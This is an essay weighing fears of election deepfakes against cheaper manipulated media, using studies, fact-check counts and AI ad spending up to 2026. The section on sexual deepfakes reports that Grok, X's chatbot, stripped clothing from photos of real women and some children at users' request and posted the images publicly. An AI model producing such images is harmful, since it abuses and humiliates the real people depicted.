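Chesney and Citron made the fullest case for worrying about deepfakes. They argued that a dangerous technology stays rare only if it needs something scarce, as a nuclear weapon needs plutonium. Deepfakes need only knowledge and data, which spread easily. A New York Times reporter had already put his own face on the actor Chris Pratt's body, with semi-realistic results, using a free program, 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of Pratt.

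They also stressed timing. Voters cannot change their votes after election day, so a fake released the night before only has to be believed until the polls close. Farid made the same point in Knowable Magazine, and added that a fake video of Jeff Bezos announcing poor profits could move stock markets within minutes.

Chesney and Citron's most persuasive point is that a deepfake could avoid the weaknesses that limit a shallowfake's damage. They open with the doctored pictures of Emma González, which many people believed. They argue that the damage stayed limited partly because the genuine image was already circulating widely and partly because the fakes were poor. A good deepfake of a private conversation would have neither weakness, since there would be no genuine version for a fact-checker to produce. They also recall that Russian trolls once invented a chemical disaster in Louisiana and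 an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta, hoaxes that did not spread far because they lacked evidence, which a deepfake could have supplied.

However, most of the deepfakes in their article are hypothetical, and most of its real cases don't involve deepfakes. For example, they suggest that false quotations planted on a hacked Qatari news site, without any video, may have fuelled a diplomatic crisis. The forces they expect to spread deepfakes, such as the appeal of negative and surprising news, also spread shallowfakes. They cite a study of false stories in general, which found that Twitter users were 70 percent more likely to retweet falsehoods than accurate news.

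Much of the disagreement is about time. Wardle described what was circulating in 2018, while Chesney and Citron described what would soon be possible. Both accounts can be right, but they suggest different priorities. If defences take years to build, the current size of a problem is a poor guide to when to start work on it, and by Wardle's own estimate only about four years remained. Farid treated the two problems as one. Farid told Dupuy and Ortutay that the Pelosi video was "a canary in a coal mine" and asked how the public and Facebook would cope with more complex fakes if they could not handle this one.

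### Allies with different reasons

Several specialists shared Wardle's ranking. Camille François, of the network analysis firm Graphika, told Axios that deepfakes were not her first worry, because well-funded disinformation campaigns found fakery inefficient and instead stole divisive material or repurposed what already existed. Her example was someone denying a chemical attack by posting a photograph of the same place taken before the attack. Linvill was closer to Wardle's own concern and expected deepfakes to be less of a problem than "funny memes".

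Sam Gregory of WITNESS, who had seen relabelled videos incite violence, also worried about what deepfakes would do to genuine evidence. He told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil feared a video of a police officer killing a civilian would no longer be enough to start an investigation. Gregory put shallowfakes first because they were already a problem, but he continued to prepare for deepfakes.

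These reasons are affected differently as deepfakes get cheaper and better. François's depends largely on cost, and by 2019 a custom deepfake video already cost as little as $2.99. Wardle's claim about persuasion doesn't depend on cost, because if partly true material persuades people better, it will still do so when deepfakes are free. Gregory's worry about evidence becomes more serious as deepfakes improve, since each convincing fake makes the excuse easier to believe.

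## How the claim has held up since 2020

Fact-checkers rarely dealt with AI-made fakes in 2020, but now do so routinely. That alone doesn't refute Wardle, because fakes can be common without fooling many people. They can also do harm without fooling anyone, a possibility mostly missing from the debate about elections.

### The 2020 election

Wardle's ranking held in the 2020 US election. Nieman Lab concluded afterwards that deepfakes had not played the role people feared, because convincing ones were still hard to make and there were many easier ways to lie. In one clip from the last days of the campaign, someone had edited the signs at a Joe Biden rally in Minnesota so that he seemed to greet a crowd in Florida with "Hello, Minnesota".

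The same article gives detailed results from an experiment by Barari, Lucas and Munger that compared deepfakes with other kinds of false report. The researchers hired a professional impersonator of Senator Elizabeth Warren, filmed her acting out invented scandals, and used the footage to make deepfakes. They then placed a scandal in a mock social media feed as a video, an audio recording or a text headline. Of those who saw the deepfake, 47 percent thought the scandal was probably real, compared with 48 percent for the audio and 43 percent for the headline. Among those who saw a sketch presented openly as comedy, without deepfaking, 30 percent thought so.

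These numbers are not reassuring, since a headline anyone can type fooled almost half of its readers. The experiment also tested 2020 technology and included no shallowfake.

In a second test, participants judged whether eight news videos were real, and got 55 percent right. Republicans and Democrats were about equally good at spotting fakes, but they tended to reject real clips that embarrassed their own side. For example, 58 percent of Republicans but only 22 percent of Democrats accepted a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with Russia's president. The liar's dividend depends on this behaviour, which can occur without a deepfake.

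### The four-year estimate

Wardle's December 2018 estimate pointed to about the end of 2022, but the most feared kind of deepfake arrived nine months earlier. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers put a fake video on a Ukrainian television channel's website in which President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to tell his soldiers to lay down their arms. The head fitted the body badly and the voice was wrong. Zelensky posted a real video in reply the same day, and the fake had no visible effect on the war. Ukrainian officials had warned two weeks before the fake appeared that one was likely, which is the "pre-bunking" Wardle had been urging.

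The tools improved quickly after that. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a program that anyone could download and use to make pictures from a written description. In January 2023 ElevenLabs opened a voice-cloning service that needed only a short sample of speech. A forger no longer had to collect a thousand pictures of the target. Wardle's forecast of "roughly four years" was very close to when the technology became good enough and widely available, though she gave no method, so luck may have played a part.

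The estimate was less accurate as a forecast of political harm, which came more slowly. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, mention an AI-generated picture of a bombed Pentagon that triggered a stock-market sell-off in 2023. The market soon recovered, so this was a mild version of the shock that Farid had predicted. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, the sort of audio impersonation Wardle had worried about in 2020. But in that year's elections, which involved more than half of the world's population, fewer people used AI to fake events involving candidates than researchers had expected. Daepp and colleagues note several exceptions in which observers thought a fraudulent deepfake had made a difference.

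### How common AI fakes have become

Shallowfakes still outnumbered deepfakes in a study of the Philippine midterm elections of May 2025. Gonzales and Chua (2025), in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*, analysed 35 altered claims that members of the fact-checking coalition Tsek.ph had identified during the campaign. They classed 24 as shallowfakes and 11 as likely deepfakes. One set of shallowfakes turned a television host's real endorsement of one Senate candidate into videos backing twelve others. The likely deepfakes included one of Vice President Sara Duterte speaking Mandarin, and ten of the 11 had manipulated audio.

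The sample is small. It covers only altered material, so it may leave out genuine pictures with false captions, and some of the deepfakes promoted financial scams rather than candidates. These last two points suggest that shallowfakes had a larger lead in political deception than the count shows. Even so, two to one is a much narrower margin than in 2018, when deepfakes were almost absent from campaigns.

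The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) provides larger counts. Its network of fact-checkers reports each month how many of its articles dealt with AI-made or AI-altered content. EDMO BELUX (2026), its branch for Belgium and Luxembourg, called the December 2025 share a record. The later figures come from EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026) for June, Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026) for July, and EDMO's *After Ceuta, disinformation fuels racism and religious intolerance* (2026) for September.

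| Month | Fact-checks | Involving AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 1,605 | 252 | 16% |
| June 2026 | 1,361 | 210 | 15% |
| July 2026 | 1,397 | 253 | 18% |
| September 2026 | 1,525 | 235 | 15% |

The share of fact-checks involving AI dipped in May and August and shows no clear upward trend over these months, although the generators kept improving. In each month listed, more than four in five fact-checks did not involve AI. Many of these dealt with plain false statements, such as an invented confession by Angela Merkel about migration, rather than with shallowfakes. Older methods were still in use, though. In June 2026 people passed off footage of football fans in Poland and Spain as protests in Albania against a property project of Jared Kushner's.

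The share of fact-checks that involve AI is also a poor measure of how widely AI fakes spread. Two of the five false stories that EDMO listed as the most widely circulated in Europe in September involved AI content, at least in part. Five stories are too few to establish anything, but AI fakes may be spreading more widely than their share of fact-checks suggests.

The British charity Full Fact is checking more content that it suspects involves AI. It published four such fact-checks in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025 (Full Fact, 2026). By October 2026, AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026).

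The charity Full Fact reported in June 2026 that misleading use of genuine information was more common than fabrication, which is close to what Wardle said in 2018. Much of this material is low-tech. Before the May 2026 local elections, Full Fact found more than 50 campaign leaflets that contained a chart or graphic. At least 14 of them made claims about how local people would vote that were unsourced, poorly supported or otherwise misleading. Some presented national polls as local ones, and several displayed their data misleadingly, for instance with bars out of proportion to the numbers.

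Full Fact cautions that fact-checkers choose what to write about, so its figures don't measure how common AI content is online. They could overstate its prevalence, because a strange AI video is an attractive subject for an article, or understate it, because a fake that nobody recognises is never counted. In 2023 Wardle objected that labelling individual posts misses the larger pattern, and her objection also applies to all of these counts.

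### When AI became the cheap option

The 2018 contrast between deepfakes and shallowfakes rested partly on how hard each was to make. Deepfakes took skill, time and computing power, so a propagandist had good reason to relabel an old video instead. Once anyone can generate a clip by typing a sentence, that reason disappears, and the fact that a video is AI-made no longer implies that it took skill or resources to make.

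Growth in the share of fakes made with AI may partly reflect the same people switching tools, without a matching growth in deception. For example, someone who wanted views from a flood used to find footage of an earlier flood and change the caption. In September 2026, European fact-checkers found AI-generated videos of floods in Nepal and Tibet and of a volcanic eruption in Indonesia, which EDMO thinks people probably shared to make money. The effort and purpose behind these videos resemble those behind the relabelled videos that worried Gregory in 2019.

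The switch from recycled to generated video still matters to the people who check it. An investigator can expose a recycled flood video by finding the earlier copy. A wholly generated video has no earlier copy, so the investigator has to show that the event didn't happen, or didn't look like that, which usually takes longer.

Political advertising has changed in the same way. Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the spending in the 2024 election cycle, which implies a 2024 total of about $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups were responsible for 90 percent of the ads.

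The Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks campaign advertising, followed the rise in AI-generated ads during the campaign. In early October, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout and Franz, 2026) described a patchwork of state laws under which many ads did not disclose the use of AI. Ten days later, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) put the project's tally at 220 ads made at least partly with AI. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that more than 70 percent of the AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

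The sums cover promotion, not production. Dividing $137 million by 220 ads gives about $620,000 per ad, most of which presumably bought airtime and online placement. Spending therefore roughly indicates how many people saw AI-made material, but not how many were deceived by it. Rogelberg describes uses that ranged from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. Failing to notice that a street scene is artificial does a viewer very little harm, but believing the monologue leaves them with a false idea of what the candidate said.

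Many of the ads fall somewhere between those two. According to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), AI let Republicans show their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Campaigns could already do that by combining photographs, so only the technique is new. The early alarm also centred on hoaxers and hostile states, while the heavy users in 2026 were campaigns and their allies, who paid to show the results to voters.

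### What the word "deepfake" leaves out

Wardle complained in 2018 that deepfakes took attention away from more ordinary manipulation. Daepp and colleagues found a similar problem six years later, but the neglected material now included other uses of AI. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections. The interviewees in both places included "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and those in India also included people who make political content, such as influencers and consultants.

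The defenders had mostly expected AI to produce deceptive attacks on candidates. Taiwanese groups trained the public to spot signs of AI, Indian newsrooms and fact-checkers set up units to analyse deepfakes, and both places acquired detection tools. The attacks came, but they were a small part of what people did with AI. To describe the rest, the researchers sorted AI portrayals of politicians by whether they flatter or attack the subject and whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden:

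| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Flattering** | "Soft fakes", such as a cloned voice of a candidate singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate has authorised, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| **Attacking** | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders swapped into a Bollywood scene about failure | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial remarks |

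Only the last group matches what the defenders had prepared for. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious because they feared defamation suits and damage to their reputations, and doing so did them little harm. The consultant Ritwick Shrivastav, who had made one picture look like a cartoon, told the researchers that people who understood its message didn't care whether it was real.

Other uses didn't portray politicians. In one, "AIPasta", someone has a language model rewrite the same message many times so that it seems to come from many people. Older campaigns copied and pasted identical text, which moderators and fact-checkers could easily spot. The researchers cite an experiment in which varied messages were also better than copied ones at convincing readers that a real consensus existed. A deepfake detector can't help here, because each post may be an ordinary opinion and the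 deception is in how many people seem to have written one.

Daepp and colleagues conclude that AI mainly made propagandists more efficient. It helped them avoid detection, work in more languages and turn text into video, while cheapfake methods could often already produce realistic pictures. This supports Wardle's objection to the fixation on deepfakes, but it also weakens her reason for worrying less about the technology, since AI was already helping with the repetitive, low-grade persuasion that she considered more dangerous. Daepp and colleagues also point out that most video platforms still lacked reverse search, which First Draft and WITNESS had asked for six years earlier.

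The interviews can't show how often anyone used each technique. Influencers who agree to speak to researchers have little reason to admit deceiving voters, so the study probably understates hidden attacks. The fieldwork also ended in June 2024, before the video generators of 2025 and 2026 came out.

### How much harm the AI fakes do

*AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a study by Full Fact and the University of Westminster, examines the potential harm of 112 items from January 2025 to March 2026. The items include videos, audio, altered images and false statements by chatbots, and people across the country had seen them tens of millions of times. The researchers assessed each item with a model, developed over four years, that estimates whether a false claim could lead to specific consequences such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health.

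They judged 94 of the items (84 percent) to be substantively misleading and the other 18 only narrowly inaccurate. But only 46 (41 percent) had a substantive potential to cause or contribute to one of the specific harms, and the other 66 had little or none. So most of these AI fakes, including many that would mislead a viewer, would probably do no identifiable damage.

The researchers present their collection as a snapshot, so the 41 percent figure doesn't apply to AI content in general. The model also estimates potential harm, and much of that harm is diffuse. The researchers sorted 58 possible outcomes by who might suffer, and 39 of them would affect a large part or all of society, for instance by shifting political attitudes. Those effects are the hardest to confirm, and Wardle's fear about the slow influence of memes is similarly hard to confirm.

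Every item in the study involved AI, so the study can't show whether AI fakes are more harmful than shallowfakes. A recent British case suggests that the technique matters little. After a fatal attack on children in Southport in 2024, false claims about the suspect's identity spread widely before riots broke out. A false name typed into a post was enough to mislead people without a doctored picture. According to Full Fact, a small number of accounts with large followings amplified the claims.

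Worry about fakes may do harm of its own, as Wardle warned. In a YouGov poll for Full Fact in March 2026, only 3 percent of British adults found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one. Four in five were concerned about political misinformation, and 27 percent of that group said it had affected how likely they were to vote. People are poor judges of what changes their behaviour, and the question covered all political misinformation, so the poll can't separate the effect of AI fakes from the effect of alarm about them.

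### Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes are the clearest exception to Wardle's ranking. All of her arguments about persuasion depend on the idea that a fake works by being believed. A fake nude humiliates its subject even when every viewer knows it is fake, so fact-checks and public scepticism give little protection.

Fact-checkers' counts also largely miss this harm, because victims need the picture taken down rather than ruled false. In the Full Fact and Westminster study, only one of the 58 possible outcomes concerned abuse of a specific individual. That low number reflects how people collect examples of misinformation and is not evidence that such abuse is rare.

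The abuse became much easier to commit as image tools spread. In 2019 a user had to find an app such as DeepNude. In early January 2026 users of X were asking Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot, to remove the clothes from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Grok often posted the results publicly in reply to the victim's own post.

Lawmakers have acted more firmly against these images than against political fakes. The European Commission announced in December 2026 that an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps had begun to apply. The ban, introduced by an amendment to the EU's AI Act, also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It lets regulators act against companies that offer such tools, but it will probably do less about image models that people already run on their own computers.

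Action against sexual deepfakes may also have restrained political ones. In Taiwan, police arrested a YouTuber in 2021 who had been selling deepfake pornography of well-known people, including politicians. Daepp and colleagues think continuing coverage of the case made people more aware of the legal risk. In India, someone put the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body, and the prime minister was among those who objected. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who runs an AI media company in India, told the researchers that he stopped making deepfakes for a time and at first wanted no political clients. He later added a visible watermark to his work.
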